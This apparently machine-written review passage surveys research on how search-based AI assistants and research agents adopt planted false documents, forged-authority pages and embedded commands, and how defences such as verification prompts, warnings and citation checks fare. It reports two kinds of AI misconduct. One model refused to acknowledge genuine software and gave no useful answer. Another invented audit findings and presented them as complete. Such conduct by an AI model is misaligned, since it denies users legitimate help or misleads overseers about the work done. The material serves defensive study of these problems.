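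Huang and colleagues tested this by changing the counterexamples used in training. A retriever learns by comparing a passage that answers a question with counterexamples that don't. In one version, the counterexamples were passages that people had marked as relevant to other questions, so they had similar surface qualities to the relevant passages. The retriever then had only a slight preference for machine-written text, averaging −0.023 on a scale from −1 (only machine-written results) to 1 (only human-written). When the counterexamples came from the wider collection, the average was −0.109.

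This is the best available evidence that a cue which was informative in training can later become a bias. Huang and colleagues acknowledge its limits. Changing the counterexamples also changes how difficult the training is, and the less biased retriever was worse at finding relevant passages. The two qualities they measured were also only very weakly related to individual scores. Across about 57.6 million question-document pairs, the correlation between perplexity and score was between −0.033 and −0.021. The retrievers probably also learned other surface qualities, which nobody has fully identified.

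### Machine-written text as evidence

Source bias affects which documents a search returns. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested whether the model that writes the answer has a similar preference. They paired a Wikipedia passage with one that a language model had written for the same question, and kept only pairs in which exactly one passage led to the right answer. The passages were similar in length and appeared in random order.

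On Natural Questions, GPT-4 gave the right answer only 17.7% of the time when the Wikipedia passage was the correct one, though it had answered all of these questions correctly when it saw that passage alone. When the generated passage was the correct one, it was right 91.3% of the time.

Much of this preference seems to arise because the generated passages match the question closely and are complete, and less because a machine wrote them. The generated passages resembled the question more than the Wikipedia passages did, and the models favoured them more strongly when this difference was larger, in line with the relevance effects in ConflictingQA. The generated passages were also complete, whereas the Wikipedia ones were fragments of about 100 words cut from articles. Tan and colleagues therefore cut longer generated passages to the same length. On a scale where 0 means no preference and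 1 means always following the generated passage, GPT-3.5's score fell from 0.75 to 0.49 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.26. The cut passages still resembled the question more than the Wikipedia ones did, so machine style may explain little of the remaining preference.

Later studies disagree about whether models prefer machine-written text. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026), in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines*, changed Wikipedia pages in 13 ways, some using language models and some using simpler software. They then tested how well four models answered 2,391 questions using these pages. Accuracy depended mainly on whether the changed pages still contained the right answer, and the models showed no separate preference for machine-written versions. But each set of documents used only one kind of rewriting, so the models never saw machine-written and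 human-written pages side by side. Ross and colleagues also cite a 2025 study in which models' preference for their own text disappeared on factual questions.

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) found that the newer models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 strongly preferred their own articles. A model answered a question from web pages, then expanded its answer into an article, which replaced one of the pages. The model then answered the question again, and the process repeated. The models cited their own articles more often than the articles' share of the sources would predict, and Druck and Smith report that this held after they controlled for quality.

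One such article had a large effect. Druck and Smith had GPT-5.2 Chat answer each question ten times and checked whether all ten answers named the same products, places or people. They did for 3.0% of questions when all the sources were original, 22.8% when a self-written article replaced one source, and 28.7% when such articles replaced every source.

An article the model wrote itself restates an answer to the exact question, so it should fit the question better than most web pages do. Controlling for quality may not remove that advantage. The questions also had no single right answer, such as who the best Twitch streamers are. The experiment shows that models favour their own articles, but not that they would accept a false claim because a machine wrote it.

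### Documents and prior knowledge

Models may also accept false documents because developers train them to use the material they receive, since a system that ignored its search results would be useless. Zhu and colleagues cite *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), an early study of conflicts between documents and a model's prior knowledge, as evidence that false context can override that knowledge.

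Tan and colleagues found the same in part of their test. They selected questions on which the generated passage, the Wikipedia passage and GPT-3.5's memory gave three different answers, and only Wikipedia's was right. GPT-3.5 followed the generated passage 67.8% of the time, Wikipedia 12.9% and its memory 0.9%. Agreement with prior knowledge therefore can't explain why it preferred the generated passages.

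In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) added the user as another source of claims. They gave 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families multiple-choice questions on common sense and arithmetic. In some prompts, a document, the user or both stated an answer before the question. These statements followed neutral templates, so they had little of the authoritative style or detail of a professional-looking report.

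When the user or a document contradicted a model's correct answer with a wrong one, the models kept the correct answer only 31% to 41% of the time on average, depending on the source and the question set. They accepted corrections to their own wrong answers 78% to 90% of the time. Most of the models therefore accepted outside claims without distinguishing well between helpful and harmful ones. Cues may still determine which of two conflicting documents a model follows.

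Documents influenced the models more than users did in 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant, increased the documents' relative influence. Li and colleagues divided the user's influence by the document's, so a ratio below 1 means the document mattered more. The average ratio fell from 1.19 to 0.85 for the Llama models and from 0.95 to 0.84 for Qwen3. The researchers suggest that post-training may reward reliance on authoritative sources. That is plausible, but post-training combines many kinds of examples and rewards, and the comparison doesn't show which of them caused the change.

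Models also seem to rely more on outside claims when they can't work out the answer themselves. On arithmetic, reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 50% to 95%, and the share of influence that came from the model's own answer rose from 25.6% to 57.2%. On common-sense questions, reasoning raised accuracy only from 82% to 84%, and the share rose from 30.9% to 34.0%. This fits Luo's results for unfamiliar product categories.

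Some of this behaviour may be a response to surface features of the text rather than a judgement about sources. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* found that, when no document contradicted the claim, models favoured several paraphrases of one piece of evidence over independent evidence. The paper attributes this to features such as how often certain words appear and which text comes first.

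### Checking a document and using it

A model might be able to recognise a false document and still use it in a report. The clearest example is MisKnow-Agent, where agents adopted false conclusions from documents that the same models had rejected when acting as verifiers.

The experiment kept only documents that all five verifiers rejected, so their agreement can't show how good they were at detecting falsehoods. A verifier that rejected everything would also have agreed with the others. If any verifier classified a document as real, the system revised the document and tested it again, up to a limited number of times.

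Zhu and colleagues asked the verifiers whether a document's central claim was true, but did not warn the agents that a document might be false. The agents also had many other documents to read and a long report to write. The missing instruction can't fully explain the difference, though, because telling the agents to verify evidence reduced their adoption of fabricated documents but did not end it.

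The timing of the false papers also mattered, and its effect differed between the two frameworks:

| When the false papers appeared | DeerFlow | WebThinker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first search results | 53.3% | 27.7% | 40.5% |
| During later searches | 49.7% | 38.7% | 44.2% |
| After the last search, just before writing | 83.3% | 87.7% | 85.5% |

In the last condition, Zhu and colleagues kept all the genuine results and added up to three false papers to the end of the final search results. The agents still adopted the false conclusion in most reports, even though they had already collected the genuine evidence.

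Early exposure to a false claim may be less harmful because the agent has time to find contrary evidence, or because the claim drops out when the system shortens its notes. WebThinker's results suggest that shortening the notes matters, since WebThinker compresses evidence more than DeerFlow and did better than it only when the false papers came before the final stage. Part of the difference could also come from whether the agent saw the false papers at all, since they appeared during the later searches only if they matched one of its queries.

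Similar gaps appear elsewhere, for example with GPT-5.5 and the papers from the same clinical trial. The ability to reason does not prevent the problem, since refined fabrications raised belief in false claims even in GPT-5, a reasoning model. None of these experiments shows what happens inside a model when it fails to use something it can recognise.

### How a citation gets attached

*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) examines the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to study the narrower question of how it decides to add a citation. The researchers gave the model simple factual questions, each once with a document that answered it and once with an irrelevant document. They told it to cite the document only if it used information from it.

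The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other, a method called activation patching. If copying the values from one component changes the model's tendency to cite, that component helps to cause the citation. They measured the tendency as the model's score for an opening bracket, which begins a citation, minus its score for a full stop, which would end the sentence without one. The effect of a patch is then:

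effect = (patched run − irrelevant run) / (relevant run − irrelevant run)

For example, suppose the difference is 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch. The effect is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the patch restored half of the tendency to cite.

Matching names in the document and the question strongly influenced whether the model cited the document. When the document stated that Kampala is the capital of Uganda and the question asked for Uganda's capital, an early layer of the model processed "Uganda" in the document and passed a signal to the same word in the question. Changing the internal values at that second "Uganda" could restore or remove the citation, even though the text of the question was the same in both runs. Many components in later layers then combined to produce the citation. Disrupting one of them removed over 60% of the tendency to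 cite, but no component could reliably produce a citation on its own.

To confirm that these components cause citations, the researchers strengthened or weakened them. Multiplying their output by 1.2 restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no change in the answers. Weakening some of them removed 9 of 13 unjustified citations. This is stronger causal evidence than most of the other explanations have, but it concerns only whether this small model adds a citation.

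A citation doesn't show which source the model trusts, or that the model used the cited document for its answer. The internal values at the answer were not among the main influences on the citation. Van Dort and Heuss therefore suggest that the model may produce the answer and the citation by partly separate processes, though they did not trace how it produced the answer. If so, this could help explain the CiteShade results, in which models credited false answers to genuine sources.

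The design also doesn't show how crude the matching is. The irrelevant documents were about different facts, so matching names was a good way to find the relevant ones. A harder test would use a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital, which a model relying only on matching names would also cite. In the lighthouse case, both the report and the council's page name the lighthouse, so matching names would give the assistant no reason to cite one over the other.

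### When trusting a cue is reasonable

Relying on a cue can be reasonable, because nobody can verify every document. In the first row of the table above, a reader who ignored file numbers would lose useful information. A cue's usefulness depends on how often it appears in true and false documents among the results for a particular question. It can be much less reliable in those results than on the web as a whole, because a forger can write a page for exactly that question.

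In some collections, the cues hardly matter because readers can rely on the control over who adds documents. If a town archive accepts documents only from its own staff and 99% of those documents are accurate, a document from it is 99% likely to be accurate even if file numbers are worthless as evidence. Readers can't assume the same of a document on an open website, even if it has the same file number.

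A cue can also regain its value if someone checks it. Suppose an archivist looks up the file number in each document and finds that the file supports the stated date for 60% of true documents but only 1% of false ones. A successful check multiplies the odds that a document is true by 60, which raises a 50% probability to 98%.

The usefulness of fluent writing as a cue has probably declined more than that of most other cues, because AI-generated pages are now common. Druck and Smith used GPTZero to classify the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions. It labelled 38.9% as at least partly AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These shares are much higher than the 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos estimated across four products, but the two studies used different questions, and Druck and Smith counted mixed pages as AI-generated.

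The motive to deceive also matters. Few people would gain from inventing a lighthouse's reopening date, so an assistant would usually be right to trust a harbour-board report about it. A report in the same style that recommends a supplement deserves more doubt, because someone may profit from selling the supplement.

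## What protects against false documents, and how far can retrieved evidence be trusted?

A file number becomes useful evidence when someone looks it up, so more checking is an obvious defence against false documents. Researchers have told agents to verify what they read, had a second agent review the finished report, attached warnings to documents, and tested whether citations match the sources behind an answer. Most of these checks reduce but do not eliminate the false claims that models adopt, and some also lead models to reject true ones.

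### Instructions to verify

The simplest check is a paragraph added to the user's question. Zhu and colleagues, whose MisKnow-Agent tests exposed deep research agents to false papers, used one to instruct agents to treat retrieved information as unverified until they had corroborated it, and to qualify or omit weakly supported claims. They also tested a second defence, in which another agent running on the same model went through the finished report claim by claim, searched for evidence and made corrections. They tried both in the DeerFlow framework with three models.

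| Defence | Adoption rate across the three models | Adoption rate for Intern-S1-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60–76% | 76% |
| Instructions to verify | 37–57% | 57% |
| Check of the finished report | 20–58% | 58% |
| Both | 15–62% | 62% |

Using both defences worked best for DeepSeek-V4 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, but for Intern-S1-Pro it did slightly worse than either defence alone. Each condition covered 100 tasks, so a gap of 4 or 5 points could be chance. Chance less easily explains why the second defence added nothing. The instructions alone left 75% of Intern-S1-Pro's adoptions in place (57 of 76), and the report check alone left 76%. If the two had worked independently, together they would have left 57% of the adoptions (0.75 × 0.76), for an adoption rate of about 44% rather than the actual 62%.

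Zhu and colleagues suggest that the second agent went wrong because it searched the same pool of documents as the first, which included the false papers. An agent checking the lighthouse date this way would search for a reopening on 3 October 1887, and the best match would be the invented harbour-board report. The agent would then treat the report as a source and keep the date. It could also restore a claim that the first agent had qualified. Searching a different collection might avoid this, but the researchers did not test that.

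Using a different model for the second check might also help. In the SearchGEO tests, Chen and colleagues planted pages promoting invented products, then had models answer consumer-technology questions and rate the credibility of their own answers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4-mini rated the same answers without knowing whether anyone had manipulated the search results. When an answer recommended the invented product, the models rated it 0.61 on average, and GPT-5.4-mini rated it 0.30. For the other answers, the two ratings differed by only 0.05.

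### Similar instructions, different results

Chen and colleagues also tested a defence prompt with instructions to scrutinise sources, compare them and watch for embedded commands. They drew on guidance from OWASP, which publishes security advice for software developers. In another version of the test, they ran the agents inside OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal AI assistants, with nearly default settings. The table shows how often the agents recommended the invented product across all six kinds of manipulation, and for forged authority alone, which used a single false page.

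| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw | Forged authority, no defence | Forged authority, OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% | 27.3% | 59.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 22.7% | 11.4% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% | 25.0% | 15.9% |

The prompt helped all three models. OpenClaw helped two of them but raised Gemini 3 Flash's rate under forged authority by 31.8 points (14 more answers out of 44). Gemini's overall rate rose by only 2.7 points, so its average across the other five kinds of manipulation must have fallen by about 3 points. Chen and colleagues did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused the increase, so a developer can't assume a model will resist false pages equally well in a new framework.

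In Luo's tests with invented brands, a prompt that urged scepticism raised the failure rate of the closed models, which only their developers can run, by 24 points on average, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro by 44 points. Luo also noticed that answers recommending an invented brand often cited community discussion that none of the altered pages contained. Signs of made-up popularity were 1.5 to 11 times as common in these answers as in answers that did not recommend one. Perhaps a model that looks harder for reasons to trust a product sometimes invents them.

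The ability to search again may explain why similar instructions helped in one test and hurt in the other. Luo's models worked from ten fixed pages, so they could not look for more evidence when a page seemed suspicious, while the SearchGEO agents could run more searches.

*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* describes a more specific instruction to cross-check anything that matches a list of known patterns of fabricated documents. Such a list can only include patterns someone has already noticed, and a forger who learns the list can avoid them.

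### Agents that stop searching too soon

Even an agent that can search again may stop before it finds the evidence it needs. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 tasks in which no single document states the answer. In one task, the agent must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. Two separate sets of records lead to the right supplier. The researchers left the records in place and added one ordinary-looking article that named the wrong supplier.

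Accuracy fell from 96.3% to 26.0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, from 81.7% to 15.7% for GPT-5.4, and from 88.7% to 1.0% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. General instructions to verify reduced these losses but did not eliminate them. The design favours the false article, because only it answers the question directly. But many real questions are like this, since a ledger or a logbook rarely contains a direct answer.

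The researchers split the probability of the false answer, d, into two parts:

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

Here r is the chance that the agent finds a refutation of the false claim before it stops searching. δ₀ is the chance that it gives the false answer if it has not found a refutation, and δ₁ is the chance that it does so if it has. If r is 0.4, δ₀ is 0.9 and δ₁ is 0.2, the probability of the false answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Instructing the agent to search longer would lower this to 0.41 if it raised r to 0.7, but it would not change δ₁. In the search logs, agents that gave false answers tended to have searched less, but some gave them after the decisive records had already appeared in their results.

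Small chances of stopping early also add up if an agent accepts a false claim whenever it stops before refuting it. If the refutation takes m steps and the agent has a chance s of stopping before each one, it accepts the claim with probability 1 − (1 − s)^m. To check the lighthouse date, an agent might have to find the harbour board's register, look up the file number and read the file. With a 20% chance of stopping before each of these three steps, it would accept the false date 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Raising the limit on searches would not help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

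### Judging what a document is for

Another defence identifies what a document is meant to make its reader believe, without first establishing whether the document is true. In Deceptive Intent Shielding, which Wan and colleagues tested on the refined false evidence in MisBelief, an analyst model reads a claim and the evidence for it, then describes how the evidence is likely to influence readers. The system places this description before the evidence as a warning.

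The warnings helped, but how much depended on which model wrote them. Warnings from GPT-4.1 lowered GPT-5's average belief in hard false claims from 3.91 out of 5 to 2.81, while GPT-5's own warnings lowered it to 3.37 and Qwen2.5-72B's to 3.51. GPT-4.1 had also written the false evidence, which may have made it better at detecting the flaws. If a score of 3 or lower counts as rejecting a claim, GPT-5 rejected 95.3% of the hard claims without evidence, 25.6% with the false evidence, and 64.4% with both the false evidence and GPT-4.1's warnings.

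Every claim in this test was false, so a model would have improved its score just by becoming more suspicious. The analyst was instructed to issue a warning whenever the evidence implied that the claim was true, which genuine evidence for a true claim also does. Wan and colleagues report no test on genuine evidence, so it is unknown how often the warnings would lead a model to reject true claims. This could happen often, since Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every true claim when Metales and colleagues added a note that three reports reprinted one wire story.

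An analyst might do better than this by giving milder warnings about true claims, but only on subjects it already has knowledge of. In an example from Wan and colleagues, the analyst judged facts as well as intent, since its warning also described the claim as having no credible historical support.

### Checking origins

Chen and colleagues argue that instructions are not enough and that a system should examine the evidence itself. They propose tracking provenance (where a document came from and who published it), testing whether sources are independent, and tracing citations back to their original source. They tested none of these proposals, and the other available experiments cover only parts of them.

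Luo tested provenance as a defense by moving more credible pages up the search results before the model read them. This helped every model but prevented only about a sixth of the recommendations for invented brands. The top result in Luo's collection was often a forum or blog on an established site, where the site's reputation is weak evidence of who wrote the page.

When several documents share evidence from one source, models can avoid giving it the weight of independent evidence if the text states its origin. But text-matching software can't reliably find that origin once a language model has reworded a copy.

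No published experiment appears to have tested whether looking up identifiers protects a search agent from fabricated documents. The nearest evidence comes from *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which checks whether numbers in papers by AI research agents trace back to the results they describe. Looking only for a matching value accepted 87% of the claims that human annotators could not trace, because the same number often occurs elsewhere. A stricter version that also scored whether the context matched certified 29 claims, and annotators agreed that 27 were traceable. Adding a test with decoy values cut the false approval rate for deliberately wrong numbers from 18.9% to 1.3%.

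A check of the lighthouse report's file number would have the same weakness if it only searched the file for "1887". The year could appear there because the board bought a boat that year, so the check has to find an entry about the reopening.

### The cost of distrust

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked like the safest model in SearchGEO's main test, where it never recommended an invented product. Chen and colleagues then asked it about add-ons for OpenClaw in ten high-stakes situations, using only genuine search results. In eight, it denied that OpenClaw or a way to install such add-ons legitimately existed. It never gave a useful answer, while GPT-5.4-mini always did.

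When false pages promoted an invented add-on, Claude's refusals were right, while GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it in all ten cases. Users of either model would have needed to know beforehand whether the search results were genuine.

Claude's distrust depended on the request and the product. The researchers changed four of the situations so that the add-on would only read information, such as reporting flight prices instead of booking flights. Claude then stopped denying that the software existed, but it still gave no useful answer in three of them. It also never wrongly denied the existence of the competing framework Hermes Agent or of ordinary developer tools. These tests had only 3 and 8 cases, too few to show how often Claude rejects genuine products in general.

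Luo's results show a similar drawback. Two filters based on consensus reduced recommendations of invented brands, but they also suppressed 52% to 79% of the legitimate ones. Such filters would probably do the most harm to small businesses that few websites mention.

Wrongly rejecting genuine documents is a bigger problem when most documents are genuine. Suppose 50 of 1,000 retrieved documents are false, and a filter rejects 90% of the false ones and 50% of the genuine ones. It removes 45 false documents and 475 genuine ones, so 91% of what it removes is genuine. A test that uses only false documents would measure the 90% rejection rate but not how many genuine documents the filter removes.

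### The source behind an answer and the source in its citation

Users can partly check an answer by following its citations. But a citation may not name the document that shaped the answer, partly because a source's position and label affect whether a model cites it. In Guo's CiteShade experiments, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the model used for most of the detailed tests, read three sources per question. When none of the sources was false, it cited the second in 25% of its answers and the first in only 6%. When Guo moved the first source's label to another text, the model cited that label about twice as often as it cited the label's original text.

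Guo then replaced one source with a false one and left two genuine sources in place. The model gave the chosen false answer 68% of the time, up from 1%. In 13 of 100 cases, it also cited a genuine source that did not support that answer. In the lighthouse example, a false date would gain credibility from a citation to the council's page, which contradicts it.

The problem was worse in models that cited more often. One of the six models rarely used citations in the requested format and almost never credited a false answer to the wrong source. Gemma-4-E4B made this error in 64% of cases with the same kind of false source, and in 84% when the source contained explicit commands.

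To find out which source shaped an answer, Guo removed each source in turn and measured how much the model's probabilities for the wording of the answer changed. This is a counterfactual test, because it asks what the model would have written without a given source. Guo then calculated a gap:

gap = (largest change from removing any source) − (change from removing the cited source)

Suppose removing the lighthouse report changes the answer by 4.0 on this scale and removing the council's page changes it by 0.5. If the answer cites the council, the gap is 3.5, which shows that the citation is misplaced. If it cites the report, the gap is 0, although the date is still false. The test can therefore detect a misplaced citation but not a false document that the model cites correctly.

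By this measure, the false source had the most influence in only 5 of the 13 miscredited answers. The cited source had the most influence in 7 others, even though it did not support the false answer. The model may have used it for related facts or wording. A narrower measure, which tracks only the probability of the false answer, gave a clearer result for simpler kinds of false source. Removing the false source made the false answer roughly 50 to 120 times less likely, and removing any other source had a much smaller effect.

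Guo used the gap as a defence. When the gap exceeded a threshold, the system removed the most influential source and generated the answer again. This lowered the share of miscredited answers from 13% to 7%, and about 40% of flagged answers became correct. The defence also wrongly flagged 15.2% of other answers that had citations, and it needed four runs of the model per question. When an attacker adapted to the defence, 12% of answers were still miscredited.

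The defence hardly worked on some of the models that cited most. For Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, the gap was often large even when all the sources were genuine, because these models did not reliably cite the source that influenced them. A threshold high enough to avoid false alarms caught nothing, and a threshold of zero produced false alarms in 28% to 45% of cases.

A more common defence is to check whether the cited source supports the claim. Guo had another language model apply this check strictly. It caught most of the miscredited answers but also rejected 59% of the citations in answers based only on genuine sources. Many of these rejections involved sentences that named a source without making any other claim, so a better checker could probably avoid some of them. Guo considers the check insufficient because it does not identify which source caused the error. It still helps readers, who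 can see that the council's page does not support the 1887 date.

### The cost of checking

Checking a misleading news article costs more than writing one. In *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), seven models wrote misleading news articles, and an AI fact-checker with web search investigated them. On average, an article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check. Checking cost 3.6 times as much as writing for articles by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 169 times as much for those by Grok-4.1-Fast, which wrote an article for about 0.13 cents.

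These ratios depend heavily on model prices and leave out human work. They also compare one article with one check. A published check can help everyone who later sees the same claim, but a forger can rewrite the claim cheaply.

Huang and colleagues found that how credible an article's sources looked had little to do with how many of its claims the fact-checker could support. Articles with more credible-looking sources named more real people and organisations, but the articles that models made up from scratch often combined real institutions with invented experts and contacts. Confirming that an institution exists, such as a harbour board, therefore gives little reason to believe a report that names it.

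Spot checks can also miss the false part. Some of the articles were real news stories rewritten to mislead, and the fact-checker could support 82.7% of the claims in those produced by one rewriting method. A reader who checked three random claims from such an article would find all three supported about 57% of the time (0.827³).

Handing the work to a language model creates another problem when there is a lot to check. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (2026), in *When Auditors Fabricate*, planted three errors in each of a set of academic papers and asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find them:

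| Papers submitted | Errors planted | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 2, one at a time | 6 | 3 (50%) |
| 10, in batches of 7 and 3 | 30 | 18 (60%) |
| 48, in six batches of 8 | 144 | 4 (2.8%) |

In the last condition, the model returned a complete table of findings, with page numbers and explanations, but it had invented many of the errors listed. Some of the planted errors were absurd phrases, such as "dolphin choir" in place of "supply chain", and the model made up others in the same style, including "telepathic squirrel". It gave no warning that anything had gone wrong, so anyone who read only the table would have thought the audit had succeeded.

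Volume may not have caused the collapse. The model found 15 of the 21 errors in the batch of 7, so one more paper per batch is unlikely to explain it. Parekh and colleagues supplied the papers as web addresses, and the model may have failed to open them and written its findings anyway. They acknowledge that their design can't separate these possibilities. They also tested only one model, once, on its free tier.

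In the conditions that did work, the model found 9 of 12 absurd insertions but only 6 of 12 statements whose meaning the researchers had reversed, such as by changing "improvements" to "deteriorations". The numbers are small, but the second result is more relevant to fabricated documents, because their errors are plausible like the reversed statements. Parekh and colleagues recommend small batches, text supplied directly to the model, and an automatic search of the original document for every error that the model reports. That search would have immediately exposed invented errors such as the telepathic squirrel, but it would not reveal errors that the model missed.

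### What a citation for the lighthouse date shows

Suppose an assistant answers that the lighthouse reopened on 3 October 1887 and adds a citation. From the citation alone, a reader learns only that the assistant attached a certain page to the claim. If the link leads to the council's page, the reader can reject the answer after reading that page, which gives the date as the early 1890s.

If the link leads to the harbour-board report, the reader will find the date there but still won't know whether it is right. Checking it requires a source outside the report. The reader could ask the board about the file number, using contact details found elsewhere, since a forger could also have invented any given in the report. A file that records the reopening would support the date. If the board has no such file, the exact date deserves no more trust than the council's vague one, and probably less.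 The blog and the forum thread that repeat the date add no support unless their writers found it somewhere else.

A developer can learn more, because the system can record every document the search returned and every passage that reached the model. The developer can remove the report and run the question again. If the answer changes to the early 1890s, the report determined the date. If it does not change, the report may still be responsible, because the blog and the forum thread can supply the same date. Removing all three would show whether the date came from these documents. These runs show which documents need checking, but not which date is correct. Meanwhile, the assistant could tell the user that its sources disagree.

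An evaluator needs to test the assistant on many such questions, including cases in which the exact date is true as well as cases in which it is false. Suppose assistant A rejects 95 of 100 false dates but accepts only 20 of 100 true ones, while assistant B rejects 80 of the false dates and accepts 85 of the true ones. A test with only false dates would favour A, although B is right in 165 of the 200 cases and A in 115. The evaluator also needs to count answers that reach no conclusion separately, as *The Web Doesn't Sit Still* does. Citation accuracy needs its own score too, because an assistant that gives 3 October 1887 and cites the harbour-board report has cited its source correctly but given the wrong date.
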